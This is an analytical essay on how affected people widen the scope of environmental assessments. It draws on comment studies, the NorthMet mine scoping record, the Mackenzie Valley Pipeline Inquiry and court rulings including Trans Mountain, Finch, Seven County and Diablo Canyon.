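Even a comment that caused a change may not have come from an affected party, since companies, advocacy groups and other public agencies also comment. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Eckerd in which more than half of the comments, and up to 80 per cent at some agencies, received only minimal acknowledgement in the final statement. Organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive reply.

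In rulemaking, an agency proposes a regulation, takes comments and issues a final rule. Researchers who study this process have found ways to rely less on agencies' explanations. *DOCKET* (2026) looks for commenters' own words in final rules. It used a language model to compare 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a final-rule provision, with the proposed rule. In 13.8 per cent of the pairs, the final rule used specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8 per cent, it addressed the same concern in the agency's own words. The comment and the provision only shared a topic in 35.0 per cent, and the agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 per cent. A human checker confirmed 80 per cent of the cases of copied language.

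Copied phrasing is better evidence of a comment's influence than an agency's thanks, because two people are unlikely to write the same unusual sentence independently. But an agency might still borrow a commenter's words for a change it had already decided to make. The sample included only provisions that the agency had altered or added, so the 13.8 per cent leaves out comments on text that stayed the same and is not a success rate for comments in general.

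*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* uses a test closer to the question of scope. It looks for draft rules that do not mention environmental justice, comments that raise it, and final rules that then address it. This sequence may be evidence that public pressure added a missing subject. Judge-Lord, who studies the same movement, found that its elite organisations had more lobbying success than the rest. A researcher could apply the test to environmental statements by recording effects missing from each draft, then checking who raised them and whether the final version analysed them. The evidence would be stronger if the agency's internal papers showed that nobody there had planned to add the effect.

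Researchers doing such a study would first have to decide what each comment asked for. Many comments contain no specific request. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of comments on rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency, classed only about 36 per cent of 70,075 comments as requesting a change. Even when a comment is clear, readers can disagree about which parts matter. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes a letter about a federal plan for solar power on public land in the western states, in which subject experts and a language model picked out different sentences as the ones that mattered. The writer supported solar power but wanted it on land that people had already disturbed, and so backed Alternative 5, which was already in the agency's draft. If the agency had then adopted Alternative 5, the letter might have counted as a success in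 a study of changed decisions, but it would not have widened the scope.

### Scoping comments on a Minnesota mine

Scoping is harder to study because agencies often publish only summaries of the comments, or nothing at all. *Comments to the White House Council on Environmental Quality* (Male, Mahr and colleagues, 2023) includes an attached letter asking the Council to make agencies publish every scoping comment in full and include the comments with the draft statement. The signers include several of Stava's co-authors, who run NEPAccess, a database of about 7,300 environmental impact statements that average 1,084 pages and usually come in about seven files. The Council has since repealed the regulations the signers hoped to amend, and many agencies can now skip the draft, so comparing draft and final statements will become harder too.

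*NEPA and the Dynamics of Public Participation in the Environmental Review Process*, a student thesis by Neumann, traces a set of scoping comments on NorthMet, a proposed open-pit copper and nickel mine near Hoyt Lakes in north-eastern Minnesota. Iron mining had collapsed in the area and many people wanted the jobs, but others feared that rain falling on the waste rock would produce sulphuric acid and pollute the water. Neumann wrote the thesis in about 2009 at Bemidji State University, and the manuscript is still labelled "Draft in Progress". It is undergraduate-style work on a single project, without statistical tests, but it examines scoping, which the larger comparison of draft and final statements leaves out.

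Neumann used a 2005 document in which the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources, one of the two lead agencies, summarised the scoping comments and answered each one. About thirty participants had raised 132 points, some of which came from several people. For each point, Neumann recorded who had raised it and whether, according to the agencies' response, it had changed the scope. She expected points from officials at other government agencies to change the scope most often, since earlier research suggested that reviewers favour experts.

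| Who raised the point | Points | Changed the scope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies only | 33 | 7 | 21% |
| Interest groups only | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| Individuals only | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Agencies and interest groups | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Agencies and individuals | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Interest groups and individuals | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All three | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Total | 132 | 40 | 30% |

Interest groups did better than government agencies, and individuals did worst. The gap was wider among the 93 points that only one participant raised, where interest groups succeeded with 15 of their 39 points and individuals with 2 of their 21. Neumann suggests that the groups may have written better comments because they had more experience and resources. The lead agencies may also have wanted to avoid being sued by groups that knew the law.

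Support from others seems to have helped only when at least three participants raised the same point. These points changed the scope 60 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for points raised by two participants and 26 per cent for points raised by one. But several people may have noticed the same obvious gap, in which case the gap rather than the number of people would explain the result.

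Individuals raised 15 of the 40 successful points, but an agency or interest group also raised 12 of those. It is unclear from the figures whether the individuals made any difference in those 12 cases. Neumann also did not separate people who lived near the mine from those who lived elsewhere, so the individuals were not necessarily affected parties. Some of the numbers are so small that two more successes would have doubled the rate for individuals commenting alone on a point, from about 10 to 19 per cent.

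The thesis has the same weakness as the study by Stava and colleagues, because the agencies themselves reported which comments had changed their scope. It also stops well before a decision. The final statement was unfinished in early 2009, so Neumann could not check whether the agencies properly analysed what they had added.

Many of the successful points concerned alternatives, but one of the most consequential requests failed. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy asked for a full study of underground mining as an alternative to the open pit. The company argued that the ore lay too close to the surface, and the state dismissed the option as not viable. According to Neumann, a full study would have been expensive and might have delayed or even stopped the project. The group made clear that it was prepared to sue.

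## The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry: a case history

Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, ran the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry for the Canadian government from 1974 to 1977. Its records let readers follow scope challenges from the first requests to the final recommendations, further than Neumann could in Minnesota. The transcripts show who asked Berger to add which subjects and who objected, and his rulings and report show how he responded.

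Canadian Arctic Gas, a group of large companies, wanted to build a $7 billion pipeline to carry natural gas from northern Alaska and the Mackenzie Delta, on Canada's Arctic coast, to southern Canada and the United States. The route crossed the northern Yukon and ran south along the Mackenzie Valley, through the lands of the Dene, the Métis and the Inuvialuit, an Inuit people. A rival company, Foothills Pipe Lines, later proposed a $4 billion line to carry only Canadian gas.

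### What the government wanted

The federal government already favoured a Mackenzie pipeline, and an inquiry could only delay it. The historian Tina Loo argues in *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* that the government decided to hold one mainly because of Indigenous and environmental opposition. Sixteen Dene chiefs had argued in court that their treaties had not surrendered any land, and in 1973 a judge ruled in their favour. The Canadian Arctic Resources Committee (CARC), a new environmental group, had also learned that the National Energy Board would not consider land claims, social effects or environmental risks when it assessed the pipeline.

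The Department of Indian Affairs and Northern Development, which controlled northern land, did not want the Board to take up these subjects, and a separate inquiry kept them within the department's jurisdiction. Robert Page, who belonged to a group that opposed the pipeline, later speculated that the government hoped a narrow, regional process would deflect the opposition. Abele, in *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry*, thinks party politics probably mattered too, because the minority government depended on a party that supported Aboriginal rights.

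A cabinet order of 21 March 1974 set Berger's terms of reference. He was to say what terms and conditions the government should attach to any right-of-way, meaning permission to cross public land, but not whether Canada should build the pipeline. He had to consider the pipeline's regional social, environmental and economic impact, and the company's plans for meeting the government's 1972 guidelines. The order also let him choose where to hold hearings, set his own procedures, and compel people to testify and produce documents.

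The 1972 guidelines were broader than the order in that they included the cumulative effects of a corridor. The government expected an oil pipeline, and perhaps a railway and power lines, to follow the first gas pipeline along the same corridor. Anyone applying to build the first line therefore had to assess the combined effect of two pipelines and compare alternative routes. The government set this scope before any participant asked for it.

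### What participants asked for and what they got

In April and May 1974, Berger held preliminary hearings in Yellowknife, Inuvik, Whitehorse and Ottawa on how he should run the inquiry. *Preliminary Materials* (Knowles and Waddell) reproduces edited transcripts of these hearings and the rulings that followed. Waddell was Berger's special counsel, so the introduction is an insider's account, but the transcripts let readers compare the requests with the rulings.

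The two sides first disagreed about timing. Arctic Gas wanted a quick inquiry because an American company was planning a rival route by tanker. The Federation of Natives North of 60°, which represented the northern Indigenous organisations, asked for at least a year to prepare. Berger refused to hurry for Arctic Gas's sake, and the main hearings began in March 1975, almost 11 months after the first preliminary hearing.

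Arctic Gas's lawyer listed eight subjects that people wanted to add to the inquiry's scope and argued against most of them. He said that the National Energy Board would deal with many of these subjects and that having two bodies report on the same thing would be wasteful. Berger ruled on the main disputes on 12 July 1974.

| Subject | Who asked for it | Did Berger include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Settling land claims before building a pipeline | All the Indigenous organisations at the hearings | Yes, they could argue for it |
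| Gas fields in the Delta, and the gathering lines from them | The Federation and an environmental group from Vancouver | Yes |
| Dams on the Great Bear River to power the pipeline | The Federation and CARC | Yes, if the dams became a serious prospect |
| A later oil pipeline in the same corridor | The Federation, though the guidelines already required it | Yes |
| Other ways to move the gas, such as a railway | The Federation, environmental groups and a railway institute | Only where a comparison helped him set conditions |
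| The effect on Canada's economy | The Federation | Only where it affected the North |
| The gas producers' revenues | CARC | No |

Land claims are the clearest example of affected parties widening the inquiry's scope. Every Indigenous organisation at the hearings raised the subject. Arctic Gas asked Berger to exclude it, arguing that "terms and conditions" could only mean things the company itself would have to do. Berger sided with the organisations. He reasoned that the order told him to consider the pipeline's social and economic impact in the North, so he could also hear arguments for a condition that the government would have to meet.

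Berger also extended the inquiry's scope to the gathering lines, which would feed gas into the trunk pipeline. The guidelines covered only trunk pipelines, and the gas producers, not Arctic Gas, would build the gathering lines. Berger included them because the pipeline could not work without them. Since the producers might not take part, he made his own lawyers responsible for finding the evidence, using subpoenas if necessary. Otherwise, the inquiry could have had no evidence about the gathering lines to assess.

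Berger supplied some of the reasoning behind these rulings. When several groups criticised the guidelines at the Ottawa hearing, he pointed out that the order's first paragraph was very broad and asked them to consider whether it let him go beyond the guidelines. He later adopted that argument in his ruling on land claims. The participants had identified the missing subjects, but another commissioner might well have preferred the company's narrower reading. Berger was an unusual choice because he had been a well-known Indigenous rights lawyer before he became a judge, so his success with these terms of reference is weak evidence of what an ordinary official would do with them.

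### Money and documents

The participants had told Berger that they could not take part properly without money. The Métis association wanted to hire field staff, get technical advice on the company's huge application and commission studies of subjects the company had neglected. The Canadian Environmental Law Association suggested several funding formulas, one of which would have set aside 1 or 2 per cent of the project's capital cost, or at least $70 million.

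The government agreed to fund participants through the inquiry, but on a far smaller scale than Arctic Gas's reported spending. The money went to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, the Northwest Territories Chamber of Commerce and an association of municipalities. In September 1975 Berger put the combined cost of the inquiry and this funding so far at roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost of the project. That would be very roughly $700,000 on Arctic Gas's estimate, though the hearings had more than a year to run. One of the groups at the preliminary hearings said Arctic Gas had spent $68 million preparing its case.

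Several environmental groups pooled their experts in a single body, which reviewed the application for all of them, while the Indigenous organisations applied for funding separately. The main participants, funded or not, had to follow the inquiry's rules, including filing a summary of each witness's evidence two weeks in advance. Berger justified the funding by saying that the companies had done extensive environmental studies but had an interest in seeing the pipeline built, so he did not want to rely on them to speak for the environment.

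Participants also needed to know what the company had already found. A speaker from Pollution Probe, an environmental group, said that a professor had written more than a hundred pages on the pipeline's social impact and that he could find no sign of this work in the application. In October 1974 Berger ordered the main participants to list, by the end of November, every relevant study and report they held, including any they might want to keep confidential. Anyone on the other side could then ask for a listed study, and Berger would rule on any objection. His lawyers had to produce a similar list for the government.

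Arctic Gas had offered to list only the studies related to each witness's testimony. Berger rejected the offer because the company could then hide a damaging study by not calling any witness whose evidence touched on it. A full list is especially useful for challenging a scope, because outsiders can't easily ask for a subject to be added if only the company's consultants know about the problem.

### Hearings in 35 communities

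Berger heard about 300 experts at formal hearings in Yellowknife, where lawyers for the participants could cross-examine them. He also travelled to all 35 communities in the region and heard almost a thousand residents. Residents could speak in their own languages, and Berger did not want lawyers to question them or trip them up. He sometimes stayed in one place for up to five days so that everyone could finish.

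The Indian Brotherhood of the Northwest Territories, which represented Dene people under treaty, had asked for community hearings at the first preliminary session. The judge in the Dene chiefs' case had set a precedent by travelling to many of the same places, according to Loo's *Travels with Tom*. The Indigenous organisations wanted Berger to finish the community hearings before he heard the experts, but he held both sets of hearings over the same period so that residents could respond to what the experts had said about their communities.

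For this to work, residents had to know what the experts had said. The Federation had asked for compulsory airtime, and Berger persuaded the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation to send a crew, which reported on the hearings every evening in English and six Indigenous languages. The broadcasts may not have reached everyone. Chief George Kodakin of Fort Franklin, whose people fished near the proposed dams, had told Berger that his community got almost no radio reception.

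The community hearings mostly supplied evidence about subjects that were already in scope. Residents described their hunting and fishing, and feared that construction would increase alcoholism and damage the land. In *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*, Berger (1977) concluded that these fears were well founded, and that food and other income in kind from the land mattered far more to the northern economy than officials had thought. An assessor could have listed "economic impact" in a scoping document and still overlooked the importance of this income.

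### How the wider scope affected the recommendations

Berger recommended that Canada never build a pipeline across the northern Yukon and that it wait ten years before building one in the Mackenzie Valley. The inquiry's wider scope contributed differently to each recommendation.

In the Yukon, Berger's main concern was the Porcupine caribou herd, which had at least 110,000 animals. He expected a pipeline along the coast to cause serious losses, but thought the full corridor would reduce the herd to a remnant within a lifetime. An assessment of the gas pipeline alone would have understated the harm. But the government's guidelines had already included the corridor, so affected people can take little credit for this expansion of the assessment's scope.

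Berger found that a pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley was environmentally feasible under strict conditions. He recommended the delay because of the pipeline's social and economic impact and its effect on land claims. In October 1974 he had told the Indigenous organisations to describe the nature and extent of their claims, so that the companies could try to show that a pipeline would not harm those claims. The companies did not convince him. He reasoned that construction would bring in more white residents, leave Indigenous people in a minority and commit governments to large-scale industry, so a settlement signed afterwards could not give Indigenous people real control over their future. He thought it would take ten years to settle the claims and set up the institutions they required. Indigenous organisations had fought to have land claims included in the inquiry, and the claims became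 one of the main reasons for his advice.

Including the gas fields also led Berger to propose a bird sanctuary and a whale sanctuary, because a pipeline would encourage drilling in the Delta and offshore. The whale sanctuary would protect the calving area of about 5,000 white whales. Berger's second volume also sets out the conditions he drafted in case Canada built a pipeline later.

### Why nobody built the pipeline

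The government did not approve the Mackenzie pipeline, but Berger's report may not be the reason. Shortly after the report appeared, the National Energy Board also advised against the project. Loo notes that the Board's reasons were largely technical and that it did not consider unsettled land claims enough reason for delay. Abele doubts that Berger's reasoning or recommendations stopped the pipeline. By the end of the 1970s, energy markets had changed and a large Arctic gas pipeline was no longer attractive. She suggests that the inquiry may have mattered mainly because it took long enough for the economic case to disappear. If so, any slow process might have had the same effect, however narrow its scope.

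The government's next decision supports her doubts. In 1981, only four years into Berger's proposed ten-year delay, it approved an oil pipeline from Norman Wells, in the Northwest Territories, to northern Alberta. The line crossed some of the same Dene territory, and the government approved it without comparable public participation. The comparison is imperfect because an oil line had different economics, but the government evidently did not feel bound by Berger's advice.

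Land claims took longer to settle than Berger had expected. The Inuvialuit reached an agreement in 1984, the Gwich'in, a Dene people, in 1992, and the Sahtu Dene and Métis in 1993. All three groups then joined a partnership with a one-third share in a new Mackenzie gas pipeline, which the Board approved in 2010. Some leaders who had opposed the 1970s project supported this one, which suggests their demand to settle claims first had been sincere and not just a way to block any pipeline. The project still failed, because gas prices fell and Imperial Oil withdrew in 2017.

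### What later reviews kept

Abele finds that many later Canadian reviews adopted Berger's methods, including community hearings, interpreters and funding for participants. The panel that reviewed the second Mackenzie pipeline held hearings in northern communities, where the conservation group WWF recorded the topics that residents raised. Members of the affected Indigenous groups sat on the panel. According to the NWT Hansard, the record of debates in the territorial legislature, a federal leaflet explained how individuals, non-profit groups and Aboriginal governments could apply for funding to take part.

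Funding still exists in the North, but federal officials decide whether the programme covers a project. They consider the project's size, its likely impacts and the level of public interest, according to the *Northern Participant Funding Program Funding Guide* from CIRNAC, the federal department for Indigenous and northern affairs. People living near a small project with a poorly understood risk could therefore go without funding, even though they might need an independent study most.

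Other features weakened. Abele says that later reviews had more constrained mandates, so a sympathetic chair would have had less room to add subjects. She lists open access to the information a developer submits among the practices that survived, but Berger had demanded more. He required Arctic Gas to list the relevant studies it held, whether or not it wanted to use them. Residents who comment early under Canada's 2019 Act may not yet know what the developer's own research has found.

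## Court judgments on effects left out of an assessment

Berger widened his inquiry because he agreed with many of the people who asked him to. When an official refuses such a request, affected people may be able to ask a court to quash the resulting decision, meaning to cancel its legal effect. If they win, the next assessment includes the findings of the missing analysis, and the next decision shows whether they made any difference.

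### Tanker traffic at Trans Mountain

Most members of the Tsleil-Waututh Nation live about three kilometres across the water from the Trans Mountain dock. In 2014 the Nation got permission to appeal the National Energy Board's decision to leave the tankers out of its environmental assessment. The court dismissed the appeal in September 2016, after the Board had finished its report. Gauthier and Gleason, the judges who wrote the ruling, objected that the Nation had never filed a motion asking the Board to change the scope. The Board was open to such motions and in July 2014 had considered one from other participants, who wanted it to study the effects of producing and using the oil.

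The Nation had kept its distance from the company since 2011 because it held that the government, not a pipeline company, owed it consultation. That position was principled, but it left no record of the Nation asking the Board for a wider scope before the appeal. One passage of the ruling suggested that this failure to ask would count against the Nation later. Another allowed the Nation to raise the issue again once the federal cabinet had decided on the pipeline, so the challenge could continue.

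The cabinet approved the pipeline that November. The Nation returned to court, along with other First Nations, the cities of Vancouver and Burnaby, and two conservation groups. Under the statute, a project included any physical activity "incidental" to it, so the court had to consider whether tanker traffic was incidental to a pipeline that ended at a dock. Federal guidance listed five things to look at:

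1. whether the activity is subordinate or complementary to the project;
2. whether the company controls it;
3. if someone else carries it out, whether the company can direct or influence them;
4. whether it benefits only the company;
5. which regulations apply to it.

Dawson (2018), the judge who wrote the court's reasons, found no sign that the Board had worked through this list. Its scoping decision gave no reasons for leaving out the tankers. The nearest thing to a reason came two years later, when the Board remarked in its final report that it did not regulate shipping. Dawson held that this was the wrong test, because the statute did not limit a project to activities that the assessor regulates. The company also had some influence over the tankers, since it could turn away any ship that did not meet its standards, and the Board had relied on this power in its own conditions.

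The government and the company replied that the mistake was harmless because the Board had studied the tankers under another statute and the cabinet had read the results. Dawson accepted that the cabinet knew the ships would probably do significant harm to killer whales. But the Board had considered only the protective measures within its own powers. The federal government could do more, such as by moving shipping lanes or slowing the ships, and Dawson held that the cabinet needed to see all the feasible options before it decided.

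The court quashed the approval in August 2018, both because the assessment had left out the tankers and because the government had failed to consult the First Nations properly. Dawson told the Board to reconsider "on a principled basis" whether to include the tankers, but did not order it to include them.

The cabinet gave the Board 155 days to do this. On 12 October 2018 the Board extended the assessment to cover shipping from the dock to the edge of Canada's territorial sea, 12 nautical miles offshore. There is little doubt that the challengers caused this change, because the cabinet traced it step by step to the court's ruling in its order, printed in the Canada Gazette (2019). Studies of public comments rarely find such clear evidence that the comments caused a change.

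The National Energy Board's *Reconsideration Report* (2019) again found significant harm to the killer whales and the related Indigenous cultural practices. It also found that the ships' greenhouse gas emissions would probably be significant. This time the Board had to treat the harm as an effect of the project, so it could no longer conclude that the pipeline was unlikely to have significant environmental effects. It recommended approval anyway, because it thought the benefits justified the harm.

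The cabinet agreed and approved the pipeline again in June 2019, less than ten months after the court quashed the first approval. This time it had to declare that the project would probably cause significant environmental harm and that the harm was justified. The Board set 156 conditions, one fewer than before, but it also made 16 recommendations to the government on matters the company could not control, including underwater noise, oil spill response and the combined effects of shipping in the Salish Sea. The cabinet promised to carry out all 16 recommendations and amended six of the conditions in response to concerns from Indigenous groups. The challengers therefore won a franker decision and some extra protection, but did not stop the pipeline.

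Twelve sets of challengers asked the Federal Court of Appeal for the permission they needed to contest the second approval. A single judge refused it on every environmental issue. The challengers had made or could have made many of these arguments in the first case. The judge also owed the cabinet a great deal of deference on how to weigh benefits against harm, and the Board had by then produced a 678-page report on shipping and related issues. He was also convinced that the cabinet would approve the pipeline again even if it received another report.

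The Supreme Court of Canada (2020) declined to hear an appeal by the two conservation groups. Six Indigenous applicants got permission to argue about the renewed consultation, but two dropped out and the Federal Court of Appeal (2020) dismissed the other four cases. The federal government had bought the pipeline company by then, and the applicants argued that this had settled the outcome in advance, but the court found no evidence for that. The expanded pipeline opened in May 2024.

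### Burning the oil from Horse Hill

The UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Finch on behalf of the Weald Action Group)* (2024) concerned a plan to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged Surrey County Council's decision to grant planning permission. In its scoping opinion, the council had asked the developer to consider the global warming potential of the oil itself, which would release more than 10 million tonnes of greenhouse gases when burned. The developer's environmental statement counted only the gases released at the well site, about 140,000 tonnes over the life of the project, and the council accepted the omission.

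The law required an assessment of the project's "direct and indirect significant effects". Both sides agreed that the oil would eventually be burned, that the resulting emissions would significantly affect the climate, and that there was an established method for estimating them. They disagreed only about whether the emissions were effects of the project.

The Court of Appeal had treated the scope of the assessment as a matter of judgment for each planning authority. All five Supreme Court justices rejected that view, because it would let two councils give opposite answers on identical facts and both be right. Their ruling made Finch's case much easier, because she only had to show that the council's choice was wrong, not that it was unreasonable.

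Three of the five justices agreed that the council was wrong to leave out the emissions from burning the oil. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, reasoned that these emissions were effects of the project because the oil would certainly be burned if the project went ahead. It did not matter that the oil would be refined first or that the emissions would occur elsewhere, as indirect effects often do. The council had also pointed to the government's policy of encouraging domestic oil production. Lord Leggatt accepted that this was relevant to whether the council should grant permission, but not to what it had to find out beforehand.

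Lord Sales, who dissented with Lord Richards, thought it constitutionally inappropriate for a county council to decide planning applications on its own view of these emissions, because central government deals with them through national policy. He also argued that effects "of the project" would not naturally include everything that happens to its product. His first point is a good reason to limit what a council can decide, but a weaker reason to keep the figures out of the assessment, because a council can publish an estimate and still follow national policy.

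The majority's reasoning in *Finch* helps challengers most when an effect is certain and easy to measure. The High Court judge had worried that the assessment of a steelworks would have to include the emissions of every car and aircraft made from its steel. The majority replied that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate was possible. The judgment therefore gives much less help to people who fear an uncertain harm, or one that depends on what many others choose to do.

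The ruling did not prevent Surrey from granting permission again after a full assessment, but it also affected other projects that governments had approved on the old basis. In September 2024 the High Court quashed permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven in Cumbria. Greenpeace had challenged the government's approval of two North Sea fields, the Jackdaw gas field in 2022 and the Rosebank oil field in 2023, as Hamid (2026) recounts for Greenpeace UK in *Jackdaw and Rosebank*. In January 2025 a Scottish judge quashed both consents because the assessments had left out the emissions from burning the oil and gas. He let the companies continue building while they sought new consents, but did not let them extract any oil or gas.

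The government agreed to a new consent for Jackdaw in October 2026. Hilson (2026), in *Waiting or Pushing?*, singles out for scrutiny how the decision deals with the emissions from burning the gas and whether the field is compatible with the remaining global carbon budget. According to EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026), the government expected the gas to start flowing within weeks, and the decision on Rosebank was still open on 22 October. As at Trans Mountain, the government had to consider an effect it had previously left out, and it approved Jackdaw a second time.

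### An oil railway in Utah

A year after *Finch*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the challengers on a similar question in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, approved the line in 2021 after an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The statement did not fully analyse the likely increases in drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast.

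Eagle County in Colorado, which many of the oil trains would pass through, sued along with several environmental groups. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the regulator could have foreseen the drilling and refining. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, but for two different sets of reasons.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, relied heavily on deference. Judges should accept an agency's choices about how far to follow a chain of consequences and how much detail to give, if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He also held that NEPA, the federal environmental review law, is concerned with the project the agency is deciding on. Effects of that project can count even if they occur elsewhere, for example when polluted water runs downstream. But an agency does not have to study the effects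 of a separate project, such as a new oil well or a refinery, just because it can foresee that someone will build one.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, gave a narrower reason. She said the law did not allow the regulator to reject a railway because of what customers might do with the goods it carried. A study of drilling and refining therefore could not have affected the regulator's decision, and NEPA did not require one. Under her reasoning, an agency that can refuse a project because of such harm may still have to study it, while the majority's reasoning could excuse that agency too.

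Her approach is much like the argument Dawson rejected in Canada, that the Board did not regulate ships. The two can be partly reconciled. The Canadian Board was advising a cabinet that did have power over shipping, so a study of the tankers could have changed the cabinet's decision. The railway regulator was making the decision itself. *Finch* is harder to reconcile with the American ruling. The Surrey project was an oil well, whereas the railway would only have carried oil from other companies' wells, but in both cases somebody was almost certain to burn the oil.

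The Supreme Court's railway decision has affected later NEPA cases. The Sierra Club challenged a federal review of the Saguaro gas pipeline in Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had reviewed only the short stretch at the Mexican border, leaving out more than 150 miles of connecting pipe within the state. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington cited the railway decision and upheld the review. Anyone in the United States who wanted to object to a pipeline assessment that stops at a dock would now face this precedent.

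The other case concerned Willow, a large oil project in northern Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management had ruled out some smaller versions because they would leave too much oil in the ground. It then approved a reduced version without explaining how that met the same standard. In June 2025 another appeals court found this unlawful but left the approval in place while the agency wrote a better explanation. Challengers can therefore still win when an agency contradicts itself, but they are much less likely to win by arguing that it should have assessed more effects, especially now that the government-wide NEPA regulations are no longer in force.

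### Terrorist attack at Diablo Canyon

The excluded risk in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) was much less certain than burning oil. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store used nuclear fuel in steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon power plant on the Californian coast. Mothers for Peace, a local group, asked the Commission to assess the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the store. The Commission refused in 2003 and gave four reasons:

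1. An attack was too remote from the ordinary consequences of licensing the store.
2. Nobody could calculate its probability, so the analysis would be meaningless.
3. NEPA did not require agencies to study the worst case.
4. A public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four of the Commission's arguments. The Commission had been reviewing and tightening security at nuclear sites since the attacks of September 2001, so it did not regard an attack as too remote to consider. The judges saw no reason why it could not describe the risk in words if it couldn't put a number on it. The argument about worst-case studies failed because the group had not asked for one. The need for secrecy might justify withholding part of an analysis from the public, but it did not justify failing to do the analysis.

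The Commission's staff added the missing analysis in August 2007. They concluded that even with terrorism included, the store would not have a significant effect on the environment. In the most severe attacks they considered plausible, the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose below 5 rem, the yearly limit for American nuclear workers. The Commission did not withdraw the licence, and the company loaded its first casks in 2009.

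Much of the reasoning behind that conclusion was secret. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing in which its representatives could examine the sensitive material, but the Commission refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2011. The group had succeeded in widening the assessment but had no proper way to check the analysis, which may well have been sound.

The Commission also declined to follow the 2006 ruling outside the Ninth Circuit. New Jersey's environment department asked it to consider an attack by aircraft before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. When the Commission refused, the department appealed to the Third Circuit, the appeals court for its region, which sided with the Commission in 2009. The judges reasoned that an attack would require both a criminal act and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it, so renewing the licence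 would not be a close enough cause of the harm. They added that the Commission had already studied severe accidents with similar effects. As a result, the law required an analysis of terrorism for a nuclear site in California but not for one in New Jersey.

The Supreme Court never settled this disagreement. Its 2025 ruling makes the New Jersey result more likely in future cases, because a judge who defers to an agency on which effects to assess would probably let it leave out the effects of a terrorist attack.

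### What made challenges succeed

| Case | What the assessor left out | Ruling on the exclusion | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tsleil-Waututh* (2018) | Tanker traffic | Unjustified | The Board found significant harm, and the cabinet approved the pipeline again |
| *Finch* (2024) | Burning the oil | Unlawful, by three votes to two | Judges quashed other consents, and the government approved one gas field again |
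| *Seven County* (2025) | Drilling and refining | Lawful | The regulator did not have to add anything |
| *Mothers for Peace* (2006) | Terrorist attack | Unreasonable | Staff found no significant effect, and the company kept its licence |

All the successful challengers could cite a statute or regulation that specified what the assessor had to cover. The exact wording mattered a lot, because the Canadian and British judges could apply the terms "incidental" activities and "indirect" effects. Once they treated scope as a question of law, they gave less weight to the assessor's own preference. The American justices left scope mainly to the agency's judgment. Under that degree of deference, a challenger can lose despite having a good argument about the harm.

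Challengers also needed standing. English law allowed Finch to sue as a local resident. American law requires a concrete injury, which is difficult to show for a harm as widespread as climate change, but the injury need not come from the effect the assessor left out. In *WildEarth Guardians v Jewell* (2013), the appeals court in Washington let people who suffered from local pollution near a coal mine argue about the mine's effect on the climate. Canadian courts can be strict about timing. Two First Nations that had not joined the first Trans Mountain case tried to raise concerns about consultation after the second approval, and the court refused to hear those concerns because they could have been raised earlier.

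A written record of the exclusion helped all three successful challengers, since a judge can't easily review a choice that nobody wrote down. A record can also protect the assessor if it gives reasons. The Canadian Board lost largely because it had given almost none. If it had worked through the five criteria and explained why tankers were not incidental, Dawson would have had much less to criticise. The American railway regulator explained why it had not gone further, which made it easier for the Supreme Court to defer. Officials who lose a case may therefore learn to write a better defence of a narrow scope.

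The courts' power to quash approvals gave the challengers leverage. The Trans Mountain company could not build its pipeline until the Board had assessed the effects of the tankers, and the owners of Jackdaw could not sell any gas without a new assessment. The Diablo Canyon and Willow projects kept their approvals while the agencies corrected their assessments, so the agencies had less reason to reconsider their decisions.

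Courts in Canada and the United States are now reluctant to quash an approval if they think the government would grant it again. This avoids pointless paperwork, but when an effect was never studied, a judge can only guess whether a study would have changed the decision. The Canadian judge who applied this rule in 2019 had fairly good reason to expect another approval, since the Board had studied the tankers twice and the cabinet had approved the pipeline both times.

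### Delay, over-inclusion and missing cases

Litigation is slow. Surrey granted permission in 2019, and Finch did not win until June 2024. Trans Mountain's tankers were left out of the environmental assessment for four and a half years. The judge who ruled on requests to challenge Trans Mountain's second approval warned of "a never-ending series of court challenges" and noted that Parliament had deliberately limited access to the courts so that lawsuits would not hold up useful projects. Kavanaugh complained that judges had turned a modest procedural law into "a judicial oak" that obstructed construction.

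The extra analysis was only a small part of the delay at Trans Mountain. The Board took about five months to reconsider the tankers, but the Nation had waited more than four years for a ruling that tankers might belong in the assessment. Canadian courts added to that wait by making challengers hold off until the cabinet had decided. Dawson dismissed all six applications that challenged the Board's report directly and allowed the eight that challenged the cabinet's order. *Federal Court of Appeal Quashes Trans Mountain Pipeline Approval* (Olszynski, 2018) agrees with her reasoning about the tankers but criticises this restriction as a departure from some twenty years of earlier rulings.

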